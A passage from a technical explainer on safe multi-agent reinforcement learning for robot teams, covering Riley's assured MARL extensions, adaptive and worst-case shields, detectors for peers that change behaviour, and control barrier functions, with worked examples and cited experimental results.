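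According to Riley, the available tools also had difficulty optimising more than two objectives at once. Battery use and total risk are already two, so a separate risk limit for each robot could not easily be added. Engineers can check further requirements on finished plans, but every plan may fail. El Mqirmi and colleagues could handle several requirements per robot because they only checked plans and did not search for the best one. As a result, 999 of their 1,000 plans were useless.

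Sometimes the model checker finds no acceptable plan. Riley considers this result useful because the operator then knows not to deploy the team. It can also mean that the experts described the task badly or made the model too pessimistic, and the model checker's output does not show which.

When a peer permanently changes its behaviour, the engineers have to correct the model and verify it again. In the basic version of AMARL, the robots then start learning from scratch.

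## Re-verifying the constraints after a change

Starting from scratch wastes what the robots learned in the parts of the building that haven't changed. Riley's thesis extends AMARL in two ways that avoid this. In the first, an engineer stops the robots, corrects the model and keeps the part of their learning that still fits. In the second, the robots correct the model themselves while they run.

### Keeping part of what the robots learned

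In the offline extension, called *partial policy reuse*, an engineer notices that the abstract model is wrong, updates it and runs the model checker again. A program then compares the old plan with the new one. Where both plans have the same robot making the same move between the same two rooms, the program copies that robot's Q-values (its estimates of long-run reward) for every position in those rooms. The robots learn all other values from scratch.

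Riley tested this on a simulated search-and-rescue task in which two robots look for flags in a damaged seven-room building. They must find at least four flags while keeping the probability of damage from unstable floors to at most 20%. Under the first plan, they never enter room A or room C. Riley then opened passages from A to C and from C to E, as if walls had collapsed, and blocked the passages from D to C and E. In the changed building, the robots could collect all six flags at no extra risk. They kept their values for rooms B, E and F, which cut the learning problem from 264 positions to 131.

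Without reuse, the robots took 450 episodes on average to find all six flags and about 1,000 to do so reliably. With reuse, they first found all six after 150 episodes and did so reliably from about episode 350. Riley calls the set-up ideal because the two plans overlap so much. The method saves less when the plans have less in common, and it currently works only with tables of values, not neural networks.

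Comparing plans is a poor way to find outdated knowledge when a peer has changed. Suppose robot 2 starts to block doorways but the plan stays the same. The program then copies all of robot 1's values, although robot 1 learned them while robot 2 kept out of the way. The verified risk limit is unaffected because it depends on the constraints, not the values, but robot 1 may need a long time to relearn. Findik, Hasenfus and Azadeh (2024) observe that leading multi-agent methods often recover slowly, if at all, after a teammate's leg malfunctions or its battery runs out.

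### Correcting the model at run time

The runtime extension uses the table of moves that Riley's program uses to generate the PRISM model. For example, a cell containing 1, 0, 1 represents a move that is possible, gives no reward and adds one unit of risk.

While they learn, the robots compare this table with what they observe. A robot at position (3, 2) knows that it is in room A and can look up how far it is from each known exit. If an exit has disappeared, the procedure is as follows:

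1. The robots switch to *backup constraints*, which confine them to areas that the change does not directly affect. They go on learning there.
2. Meanwhile, the system updates the table and generates a new model from it.
3. PRISM checks the new model against the original requirements and looks for plans that meet them.
4. A program adds up the flags and the risk in each plan and selects one by criteria that the expert has set, such as the most flags within the safety limits. The robots read this plan and rule out the actions that conflict with it.

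If PRISM finds no acceptable plan, the robots stay under the backup constraints. They are already deployed by then, and no step of the procedure recalls them or alerts an operator. They could continue until their batteries are empty, which would break a battery requirement like the one in the power plant. A time limit after which the robots drive back to their charging bay would help, if a safe route to it still exists.

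The procedure takes the requirements, the number of robots and their starting positions as fixed, so it cannot represent an extra robot. It can also miss a broken risk limit when the plan changes mid-mission, because PRISM calculates the risk of each new plan from the original starting positions, as if the robots had not yet taken any risk. Suppose a team has already used 0.15 of a limit of 0.20 and then carries out a whole new plan with a risk of 0.10. The new plan passes the check, but the total risk is 0.25, which breaks the limit. To avoid this, the engineers would have to start the calculation from the robots' current positions and subtract the risk already taken from the limit.

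### What Riley's experiments changed

For the main test, Riley used the damaged building again but did not give the robots information about the blocked and opened passages. The robots had 10,000 episodes of up to 60 steps, because with fewer episodes they tended to pursue rewards learned in the old layout. They also needed a much higher exploration rate. They improved slowly, going from usually collecting three flags to usually collecting four between about episodes 3,400 and 6,100, and their results became erratic again between about 6,700 and 8,500. By the end of all five runs, they were collecting all six flags within the risk limit.

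Riley puts the learning time at more than six times that of partial policy reuse, for which the robots had 1,550 episodes of up to 200 steps each. Measured in steps, however, it is about twice as long, at most 600,000 against 310,000.

A second, preliminary test used the building with nine rooms and surveillance cameras. Three robots with neural networks started with knowledge of only four rooms, two hallways and two cameras. Within 1,000 episodes they learned to collect three flags fairly consistently. Their results then dropped sharply twice before episode 3,000 as they discovered new rooms, but recovered each time and stayed steady for the rest of the 6,800 episodes. They never explored one room, whose flag was hard to see from outside. They also didn't collect a visible flag in another room, because fetching it would have meant passing a camera twice.

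Neither test changed a peer's policy. The robots adapted to passages, rooms and cameras, and the plan covered every robot in the building throughout. In the title of *Assured Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Robust Agent-Interaction Adaptability*, by Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), "agent interaction" probably refers to interaction with the environment rather than between peers. Riley lists this paper among the publications that share material with the thesis, in which the robots discover changes by interacting with their surroundings.

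The main test is also an easy one for safety. The changes blocked some routes and opened others, but none of the routes the robots were already using became more dangerous, so the old constraints would have kept the robots within the risk limit even if nobody had noticed the change. The result shows that a team can recover its performance without an engineer, but it provides little evidence about safety when a change causes harm before the robots notice it.

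The method also assumes that the robots can perceive risks and goals. In the camera test, each object supplied its own name to the robots' sensors. Riley warns that without reliable perception, the model checker is not guaranteed to produce valid plans. In the damaged building, PRISM readily allowed exploration of the new passages because the robots had found no risk there, so the model effectively treated an unknown risk as zero. A cautious model would instead assume that unexplored passages are risky. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has never seen the forklifts that use a quiet shortcut, and whose model predicts that the shortcut is safe. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has enough data, but this proposal is a research agenda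 and not a tested system.

### Adding a peer to the table

For the runtime method to handle a changed peer, an engineer would first need somewhere to record the change, and in the simplest case the existing cells are enough. If the peer at the crossing yields with probability 0.99, each crossing adds 0.01 expected collisions. If that probability drops to 0.95, each crossing adds 0.05, and the expected number of collisions over ten crossings rises from 0.1 to 0.5. PRISM can then look for a plan with fewer crossings.

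This works only if the peer behaves the same way every time. If the peer's next move depends on its own position and the robot's, the engineer needs a probability for each combination of the robot's room, the peer's room and the peer's next room. The power plant has six rooms, so this requires 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 probabilities, compared with 36 cells in the original table. If the peer's brakes either work or fail for a whole run, the engineer also needs a variable for the state of the brakes.

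If a replacement robot has weaker shielding, the engineer would have to add a separate set of costs for each robot, because the program applies the same cell costs to all of them. The model must also treat the peer's moves as chance events, with the probabilities from the table, rather than as choices the planner can make. If nobody knows the probabilities, the model must treat the peer's moves as those of an opponent.

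Determining these numbers is harder than including them. A robot can see a collapsed wall at a glance, but it needs many encounters to estimate the probability that another agent will yield.

### Re-estimating the model continuously

*Adaptive shielding* routinely does this kind of estimation. An adaptive shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions like any other shield, but the system recomputes it as its data change. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to traffic lights. Its model records how many cars are waiting on each of four roads and which direction the controller wants to give a green light. The shield can overrule the controller, but it aims to minimise the long-run average of two penalties, one for uneven queues and one for interfering, so it does not enforce a hard safety rule.

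For every state and action, the system keeps a count of each possible next state and estimates probabilities from the counts. Each new observation multiplies the old counts by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 and adds 1 to the count of the state that followed:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \lambda\,\alpha_j + \delta_j, \qquad \hat p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is 1 for the next state that occurred and 0 for all others, so older data count for less over time. The system computes a new shield from the current estimates every 500 seconds.

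In one simulation, the traffic shifted after 500 seconds until 65% of cars came from one road. In another, a blocked highway in Helsinki sent drivers through smaller streets, and six junctions had shields. In both, queues built up under the ordinary controller, and the adaptive shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude. Drivers who take a detour are in effect peers who have changed their policy, so these experiments are closer to the problem of changing peers than Riley's are, although they measured delay rather than accidents.

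Accidents are much rarer than queues, which makes forgetting difficult to tune. The total weight of all counts settles at $1/(1-\lambda)$. Pranger and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.3 in their main experiment, so the weight is about 1.4 observations. If the crossing robot used this value, its estimate of the peer's failure rate would be close to zero most of the time and jump to about 70% after a single failure. The robot would need a memory of perhaps 500 crossings, or $\lambda = 0.998$, to tell a 1% failure rate from a 5% one. But after a change, the estimate would take about 350 crossings, or 35 runs, to move halfway to its new value.

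*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the uncertainty in such estimates by learning an interval for each probability. The cautious version of the shield is built for the worst values in these intervals. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the cautious shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows the safest one and any other within one percentage point of it. The agent therefore always has a move, but temporarily has no safety guarantee.

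In the only one of their five test tasks with a peer, an aircraft has to keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The estimates improved most slowly on this task, because the other plane's behaviour takes more data to learn than a fixed obstacle does, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least dangerous actions. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the system rebuilt the shield every 250 episodes, 8.3% when it did so every 1,000, and 7.0% when it did so every 2,000. Frequent updates probably did worse because the early ones rest on little data. Brorholt and colleagues found that the shield can force the agent to stay on an imperfect route just because the agent has used it often and the route's intervals are narrow. Frequent updates had the opposite effect on safety in a task where an agent flies near a gravity well. With an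 update every 250 episodes, the final policy was never unsafe, but it earned almost no reward.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the true probabilities stay fixed, so all data count equally however old they are. This is dangerous if a peer changes. Suppose the crossing robot has seen 10,000 crossings with a failure rate of 1%, followed by 500 with a rate of 5%. The pooled estimate is about 1.2%, and a standard 90% confidence interval (from Hoeffding's inequality) extends about 1.2 percentage points either way. A shield built for the worst case in this interval would assume a failure rate of about 2.4%, less than half the true rate after the change.

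Recomputing a shield can be fast. For a crossing with up to nine waiting cars per road, Pranger and colleagues' program took 0.16 seconds. An earlier method that treats the controller as an adversary took 632 seconds, and with ten cars per road it did not finish within 15 minutes. Pranger and colleagues' program is faster because it assumes that the controller acts with known probabilities. This makes it practical to rerun often, but the resulting shield protects only against behaviour that the estimates of those probabilities already reflect.

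### The exposed interval

Between a peer's change and the arrival of suitable constraints, the agents follow a plan made for the old peer. If the change raises the probability of a violation to $p$ per step, and $D$ steps pass before the constraints change, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1-p)^{D}$$

when the steps are independent. With $p = 0.02$ and $D = 20$, this is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. To keep the risk below 10%, the team would have to respond within five steps. If the delay varies from case to case, the average risk is slightly lower than the formula gives for the average delay. For instance, a detector with a 5% chance of noticing the change at each step also takes 20 steps on average, and the risk is then about 29%.

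Recomputing the shield on a fixed schedule can cause a much longer delay. If the system recomputes it every 500 steps, the next update comes an average of 250 steps after a change at a random moment. With a 2% chance of a violation at each step, the chance of at least one within 250 steps is more than 99%. The first update may not be enough either, because most of its data can still come from before the change.

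### Detecting that a peer has changed

A dedicated detector can raise an alarm before there is enough data for a new model. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva's detector monitors only the team's return. It averages the return over eight episodes, measures how abruptly this average changes, and tests whether the last ten measurements differ from earlier ones. It took about 250 episodes to detect a changed reward. At 25 steps per episode, that is a delay of about 6,300 steps, which is far too long for a hazard of 2% per step.

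The faster variant, which omits the middle stage, is less useful than its delay of 104 episodes suggests. Before the change, it raised a false alarm about once every 67 episodes. If alarms came at random at that rate, the first would come about 67 episodes after the change on average, unless they clustered. The variant's alarms became no more frequent after the change. The full detector raised far fewer false alarms, so an alarm from it within 250 episodes of the change is much less likely to be a coincidence.

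In *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) monitor the agents' actions instead, with a method that limits false alarms. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the expected behaviour. The bets are fair or unfavourable as long as the agents behave as expected, so a gambler who starts with one unit of money is unlikely ever to become rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the agents are not behaving as expected.

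Their main version tests whether agents in a repeated game are playing an equilibrium, in which none of them could gain by deviating alone. At each round, the bet pays out if an agent would have earned more with some other action. If some agent could gain at least $\eta$ per round on average by switching, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected time until the alarm is at most

$$\frac{12\,\big(\ln b + \ln (4/\eta) + \ln (3/2)\big)}{\eta^{2}}$$

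where $b$ is the fortune that triggers the alarm. For two agents with two actions each and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, $b$ is 80. With $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is about 10,200 rounds. The actual delay may be far shorter, but a test of this kind clearly needs a long time for small deviations. It also measures lost profit and not danger. If a peer earns the same whether it yields or not, it can stop yielding without triggering the alarm.

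Gauthier and colleagues extend the method to Markov games, where it tests whether agents still follow a specified policy. This fits the crossing better. Suppose the policy is to yield with probability 0.99, and the robot is testing for a drop to 0.95. A suitable bet multiplies the gambler's fortune by 0.05/0.01 = 5 whenever the peer fails to yield, and by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96 whenever it yields. If the peer still yields with probability 0.99, the average multiplier is 1, and the fortune has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the peer yields with probability 0.95, the fortune reaches 100 after about 112 crossings, or 11 runs.

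By then, the peer has failed to yield between five and six times on average. The robot drives straight across, so each failure was a collision. To detect the change without collisions, the robot needs harmless evidence, such as how early the peer brakes or whether it yields to others while the robot waits. Such evidence is also usually more plentiful. For example, a peer with worn brakes probably stops later at every crossing, including those where it still stops in time.

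A long record of good behaviour can delay the alarm. While the peer yields with probability 0.99, the gambler gradually loses money. If the change comes after 1,000 normal crossings, the gambler first has to win back those losses, so the alarm takes about 710 crossings instead of 112. CUSUM, a 1954 method that Pranger and colleagues suggest for monitoring queues, avoids this delay by never letting the accumulated evidence fall below its starting level. However, CUSUM doesn't limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and it will raise one if it runs for long enough. It is probably still the better choice for a robot that works for years, as long as a false alarm only leads to a period of cautious driving.

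### What backup constraints have to assume

After the alarm, the backup constraints have to keep the team safe until a new plan is ready. In Riley's procedure, the model checker verifies the new plan but not the backup constraints, which assume that whatever the change did not directly affect is as safe as before. This is reasonable for a collapsed wall, which stays where it is, but a peer can move. The area that a changed peer leaves unaffected is the area it cannot reach before the new plan arrives, which may be very small.

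In the power plant, each robot had two rooms of its own. Robot 1 could retreat to its rooms if robot 2 started to behave strangely, but it would be safe there only with the door closed, because the constraint that keeps robot 2 out is part of robot 2's own software, which may be what has failed. Backup constraints therefore have to hold for everything the changed robot is physically able to do, at least until the robots know more about what has changed.

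The robots also have to be able to reach the backup area safely. They can't always stop where they are, because a robot that stops in the radioactive room keeps accumulating radiation, and one that stops on the crossing blocks the peer's route. The main plan therefore has to keep a safe retreat available from every position it uses, which restricts the robots even if no peer ever changes. The crossing robot, for example, would have to follow its cautious policy all the time, so it would have no separate backup policy to switch to. In such a case, a robust policy is simpler than an adaptive one.

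Small risks under the backup constraints add up if verification takes a long time. In the earlier example, the violation rate was 2% per step for 20 steps. Suppose PRISM then takes the equivalent of 1,000 steps to produce a new plan. If the backup constraints leave a risk of 0.01% per step, the total probability of a violation is $1 - 0.98^{20} \times 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.40$. With perfectly safe backup constraints, it would still be 0.33.

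The remaining 0.33 comes from the steps before the alarm, when the robots are following the main plan, so only a safer main plan can reduce it. If an alarm takes 20 steps and the total risk must stay below 10%, the main plan must keep the probability of a violation at or below about 0.5% per step, even after the peer changes. A team whose detector needs 6,300 steps would have to keep that probability below about 0.002% per step, and would gain very little from adapting.

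## Filters that block unsafe actions

Even a team that adapts well is at risk during the steps before it detects that a peer has changed. A filter can protect the team during those steps because it checks each action just before the agent carries it out, without first needing evidence of a change. But the filter protects against every change in a peer's policy only if it allows for every move the peer can make, and many filters for teams instead assume that peers obey filters too.

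For agents that choose from a finite list of actions, the usual filter is a *shield*. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes two designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the replacements can bias what the agent learns. Like AMARL, both designs need a model of whatever affects safety.

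### Computing a shield as a game

Engineers can compute a shield by solving a *safety game* between two players. One chooses the actions that the shield can control and the other chooses everything else. The second player wins if the state ever becomes unsafe. The calculation starts with the set $W_0$ of all safe states and repeatedly deletes those in which the first player has no safe move:

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \exists a_i\; \forall a_{-i}\;\; \mathrm{next}(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

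Here $a_i$ is the controlled agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is the joint action of all the other agents, and "next" is the set of states that can follow. The calculation ends when a round deletes no states. The remaining states form the *winning region*. In each of them, the shield allows only actions that keep the next state in the region whatever the other agents do. At least one such action exists, because otherwise the calculation would have deleted the state.

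Suppose a robot shares five cells of a warehouse with a peer that nobody controls:

```
bay --- crossing --- aisle
            |
          near
            |
           far
```

The robot uses the bay, the crossing and the aisle, which is a dead end. The peer uses the side road (the cells "near" and "far"), the crossing and the aisle, but is too wide for the bay. At each step, both simultaneously choose to stay or move to a neighbouring cell. They collide if they end up in the same cell or swap cells. There are 3 × 4 = 12 arrangements, and in two of them the robot and peer are in the same cell, so the calculation starts with ten safe states.

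1. The first round deletes the state with the robot in the aisle and the peer on the crossing. If the robot stays, the peer can drive into it, and if it leaves, it can run into the peer.
2. The second round deletes the state with the robot in the aisle and the peer at "near". If the robot stays, the peer can move to the crossing, which leads to the state just deleted. If the robot heads for the crossing, the peer can go there too.
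3. The third round deletes nothing. With the peer at "far", a robot in the aisle still has time to reach the crossing and then the bay.

Eight states remain, with these permitted moves:

| Robot | Peer | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bay | Far | Stay, or go to the crossing |
| Bay | Near, crossing or aisle | Stay |
| Crossing | Far | Stay, or go to the bay |
| Crossing | Near or aisle | Go to the bay |
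| Aisle | Far | Go to the crossing |

When the robot is on the crossing and the peer is at "far", the shield blocks the robot from driving into the aisle, because the peer could advance to "near" at the same moment and then trap the robot. A filter that checked only for collisions on the next step would allow the move, since it cannot cause an immediate collision.

The drawback is that the robot can never get from the bay to the aisle. If the side road had one more cell, the robot could make the trip whenever the peer was at the far end, but not while the peer stayed closer.

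### Who counts as controlled

The result changes if the first player also chooses the peer's moves. A state is then deleted only if no *joint* action keeps it safe. Both machines can stay where they are in all ten safe states, so the calculation deletes none of them. The robot may now enter the aisle with the peer at "near", because the shield can stop the peer from following. But a peer that ignores the shield can trap the robot and hit it.

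A shield can allow more actions if it treats the peer as controlled, but it must then assume that the peer obeys it. Most shields for teams make this choice. For example, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-player game in which all the agents together are one player and the environment is the other.

### Correcting a team's joint action

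ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' *centralised shield* receives the joint action that the agents propose. If the joint action is unsafe, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible to make it safe, and penalises each agent whose action it changed.

In a small example, a blue agent is in cell 3 of a six-cell row and an orange agent is in cell 4. If blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left, the shield instructs both to stay. If orange moves anyway, they collide. Blue could have escaped by moving left, but the shield kept it in place because its design assumes that orange will obey.

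They tested the shield on four maps, each with two agents, and compared the same learning algorithm with and without it. The table gives the average number of steps the trained agents needed to reach their targets, with the average number of collisions in brackets. It also gives results for a *factored shield*, which divides the map into blocks.

| Map | No shield | Centralised | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
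| ISR | 8.66 (0.40) | 7.03 (0) | 7.31 (0) |
| Pentagon | 10.96 (0.20) | 12.08 (0) | 13.20 (0) |
| MIT | 42.93 (0.90) | 28.38 (0) | 29.96 (0) |
| SUNY | 13.97 (0.30) | 11.97 (0) | 14.02 (0) |

Penalising collisions was not an adequate substitute for filtering actions. When ElSayed-Aly and colleagues raised the collision penalty for independent Q-learners, the agents still collided, and on two maps they stopped trying to reach their targets.

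The centralised shield's main weakness is its size, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. On these maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute one for more than two agents. The factored version uses a separate shield for each block of the map, such as a 3 × 3 group of cells. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it stays put. In two tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented all collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other.

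When an agent crosses into a block without permission, that block's shield has already planned the other agents' moves on the assumption that the intruder would stay out. The danger is at first limited to that block. But each shield is computed for a fixed maximum number of agents, and the intruder may push the block over that limit.

### A separate list of actions for each agent

A centralised shield needs instant communication with every agent. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this need by splitting the centralised shield into one small shield per agent. Every combination of actions that the individual shields permit must be safe, and each agent must be able to track its shield's state from its own observations, without knowing what the others did.

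The algorithm starts with one safe joint action for each situation. It then tries to add actions for each agent in turn, and accepts an action only if it is safe in combination with everything the other agents are already allowed to do. Suppose the warehouse robot is in the bay and the peer is at "near", so both can reach the crossing, and the algorithm starts from "both stay". If it checks the robot's move to the crossing first, it accepts the move because the peer is only allowed to stay, and it later rejects the same move for the peer. If it checks the peer's move first, the peer gets the crossing and the robot has to wait.

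Melcer and colleagues call this priority "right of way". It affects whether an agent stays safe when another ignores its shield. If the peer has right of way at the crossing, the waiting robot is safe even if the peer's shield fails, but if the robot has right of way, it may drive out and collide with a peer that ignores its shield. The order in which the algorithm considers agents is arbitrary, so engineers could give priority to the agents they trust least. But whoever has priority, when the robot is in the aisle and the peer is on the crossing, the robot's safety still depends on the peer's shield keeping the peer out of the aisle.

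On the same four maps, a centralised shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 possible joint actions per shield state, and the decentralised one allowed 22.07. Most of the difference comes from situations where agents are close together. Separate lists exclude some safe joint actions, as *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but neither kind of shield consistently led to better performance. No shielded agent broke the rule in testing.

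The second task involved two particles with momentum that had to avoid colliding or drifting more than ten units apart. When the agents could see only each other's relative position and started from random places, unshielded agents committed an average of 115.7 violations in 100 test episodes. Agents with decentralised shields committed none, and their average return was 80.5, compared with 33.2 for the unshielded agents. The shields had an advantage because they inferred the momentum from successive positions, which the unshielded agents could not do.

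Melcer and colleagues had to write several versions of their models because the early ones contained "subtle but serious bugs". Their shield for the four maps initially had 71,130 states, even though it covered only two agents and ignored the walls. They later extended the method to agents that observe different things, in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024).

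### Shields that merge and split

Factored shields can stop agents unnecessarily at the borders between blocks. Suppose one robot follows another towards the edge of a block. That block's shield has no information about whether the next block's shield will let the front robot in. Because the front robot may have to stop, the shield holds back the one behind. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) avoids this with shields that move with the agents.

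Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next $k$ steps. When agents come close to each other, the system computes one joint shield for the group and splits it when they separate. In tests with four agents on grid maps, both designs prevented collisions, but agents with these dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets.

The short horizon makes it possible to compute shields during operation, but these shields can miss traps. In the warehouse, a one-step horizon would find only the first of the two deleted states. A two-step horizon finds both, but a longer aisle would need a longer horizon.

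Xiao and colleagues also tested teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents in a continuous space with known dynamics. The shielded agents had no collisions, whereas 12 agents with only a penalty for collisions averaged about 38 in one task and 44 in the other. One task includes "adversaries", but they only compete for a target and are also supposed to avoid collisions. The safety proof requires every agent to be shielded.

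If an agent in a merged group disobeys, the others face the same risk as under a centralised shield, because the joint shield may rely on a move that the agent doesn't make. The system regularly recomputes the shields from the agents' actual positions, so a single lapse that causes no collision probably has no lasting effect. An agent that constantly disobeys invalidates each new shield.

The guarantee weakened when the agents had to learn the dynamics themselves. Safety rates stayed above 90% with eight agents, but Xiao and colleagues measured them per step, so a rate of 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten.

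### Computing risk over a peer's possible movements

*Online shielding* protects one controllable agent among others that nobody controls. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a service robot that inspects machines on a factory floor while autonomous transporters carry parts through the same narrow corridors. The robot only has to make decisions at the ends of corridors, so the shield can analyse its next options while the robot is driving.

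The analysis needs a model of each peer that gives the probability of every task the peer might choose at each junction. From these probabilities, the shield works out where the peers could be when the robot arrives and what could happen over the following steps. For each of the robot's options $t$, a model checker calculates $v(t)$, the lowest probability of a violation within the horizon if the robot starts with $t$ and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the option if

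$$\delta\, v(t) \le \min_{t'} v(t')$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, it allows options with up to twice the lowest available risk. If any option has zero risk, it allows only zero-risk options. Like Brorholt and colleagues' shield, it always allows the safest option, however dangerous that option is.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake loses if it runs into the other one. With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple shielded learner won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an unshielded learner, and never lost through a collision in training. Calculations always took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but took more than ten seconds on average at a horizon close to 30.

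If a peer changes how often it makes each choice, the calculated risks become wrong. Adaptive shields correct them by updating the probabilities, but only after a delay. An option with a calculated risk of zero stays safe within the horizon despite the change, provided the model gives every physically possible move a probability above zero. Könighofer and colleagues say that "truly adverse" behaviour is beyond the scope of their study.

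They also tested removing the shield after training. Without a shield during play, a more aggressive snake that had trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games. A snake that had trained with a shield won only 698, probably because it had never experienced the consequences of unsafe moves. With a shield during play, the two won 913 and 906 games respectively. This is evidence against switching a shield off after training, which El Mqirmi and colleagues did.

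### A shield built for the worst case

Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit can model a peer as an opponent that always makes the most harmful choice, instead of assigning probabilities to the peer's choices. The risk of an action is then the probability of a violation when the agent acts as safely as it can against that opponent. If the risk threshold is zero, the shield permits the same actions as the deletion procedure. The shield needs a correct list of the peer's possible moves, but it doesn't need an estimate of the peer's policy.

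In one experiment, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid without being caught by an adversary. It receives 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for each step. The researchers trained agents five times with a shield that had a risk threshold of zero and five times without a shield. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the adversary. The unshielded agents did not learn to avoid it, and the number of times it caught them rose steadily during training.

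The adversary in the experiment patrolled a fixed route, so it was much milder than the one the shield is designed for. The experiment shows that a worst-case shield can leave an agent enough freedom to complete a task, but it doesn't test the protection against an adversary that changes tactics. That protection depends on the calculation, which covers any route the modelled adversary could take. It doesn't cover a faster replacement, which could make moves that are missing from the model. The toolkit also handles only small state spaces, because it has to list every state individually.

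### Barrier functions and shared responsibility

Robots that move continuously don't have a short list of actions to check. *Control barrier functions* do for them what a shield does on a grid. Let $h$ be the distance between two robots minus the smallest safe distance, so that $h$ is now positive when the robots are safe. The rule is that the robots may approach each other no faster than a constant $\kappa$ times $h$:

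$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa h$$

It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so if $h$ starts above zero it never reaches zero. The robots can move freely when they are far apart but must slow down as they get close. A typical controller replaces the learned policy's proposed action with the nearest one that meets the condition, which requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

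The condition limits the combined speed of both robots, so someone has to decide how to divide that limit between them. With $h = 2$ metres and $\kappa = 1$ per second, they may approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second, or 1 each if they split this equally. If the peer moves at 1.5 while the first robot moves at 1, the total is 2.5, which exceeds the limit. The first robot can bring the total back to 2 by slowing to 0.5.

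The robot has to detect the peer's speed to do so. Suppose instead that the robot keeps to its half of the allowance, moving at $h/2$, while the peer continues at 1.5. The gap then shrinks at $1.5 + h/2$, and after about one second the robots come closer than the minimum distance, even though the first robot has obeyed its half of the rule throughout.

Alternatively, the robot can take full responsibility by always assuming that the peer is approaching at top speed. If that speed is 1.5 metres per second, the robot may move forward at up to $h - 1.5$. At $h = 2$, this is half the speed that equal sharing would allow. The robot must stop at $h = 1.5$ and back away below that. This rule remains valid however the peer's policy changes, provided the peer never exceeds the assumed top speed.

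The robot must also have room to back away. If there is a wall behind it, it is trapped like the robot in the aisle. Solving a safety game reveals such traps automatically, but an engineer using a barrier function has to choose $h$ to avoid them. For the same reason, the simple distance used here is adequate only for robots that can change speed instantly, and real robots need a margin for braking.

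### The constraint-manifold method

Guo and colleagues include such a margin and avoid the optimisation problem. A learned planner gives each robot a nearby target position every eight steps, and a fixed controller turns this into a safe movement. For each of the robot's three nearest neighbours or obstacles, the controller keeps a *slack variable* equal to the room left before the robot breaks the separation rule. As the slack runs out, the rate at which it can shrink falls to zero, much as in the barrier condition.

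The controller adds three components. The first cancels any change in the separation that the robot did not cause, including changes from its neighbours' movements. The second corrects numerical errors. The third follows the planner's target, but only in directions that keep the slack variables accurate. All three come from a direct formula. This cut the estimated training time to about 9 hours, compared with about 137 hours for a standard barrier-function controller.

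Guo and colleagues prove that if every robot runs this controller and starts in a safe state, the team stays safe forever. The proof assumes that each robot's controls move only that robot, that both robots in a pair apply the same separation rule, and that every robot observes the positions and velocities of its neighbours. For robots moving in a plane, it also requires that at most two separation limits be active at once, so it does not cover a robot hemmed in on three sides.

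The calculation for a single robot seems to tolerate any movement by its peers, because the first component cancels the effect, but only if the robot's motors and brakes are strong enough. Here the method relies on the peers, because the braking margin assumes that both robots brake. The margin also depends on the closing speed, so exact cancellation requires the peer's acceleration, which the proof does not assume the robot can observe. The controller could therefore fail if a peer suddenly speeds up.

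In six simulated tasks, 98.6% to 99.9% of the robots stayed safe for a whole run. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, neighbours beyond the nearest three, robots with too many active limits, and errors in estimating the neighbours' states. Most of the safety came from the controller. With a simple rule in place of the learned planner and no controller, 32% to 74% of the robots stayed safe. Adding the controller to that rule raised this to at least 96.9%. The learned planner mainly helped robots reach their goals, raising the success rate in a drone task, for instance, from 43% to 94%.

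In the tests with up to 21 robots, the map stayed the same size, and the safety rates of the learned methods Guo and colleagues compared against fell sharply. Their own method's rate was nearly perfect, but it measures the share of robots that stayed safe, not the share of runs without an incident. If 1% of robots broke the rule in runs with 21 robots, and each incident involved two of them, about one run in ten would still have an incident. All the robots used the same controller, so the results are evidence that the method stays safe when the number of peers changes, but not when their behaviour does.

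### How much the caution costs

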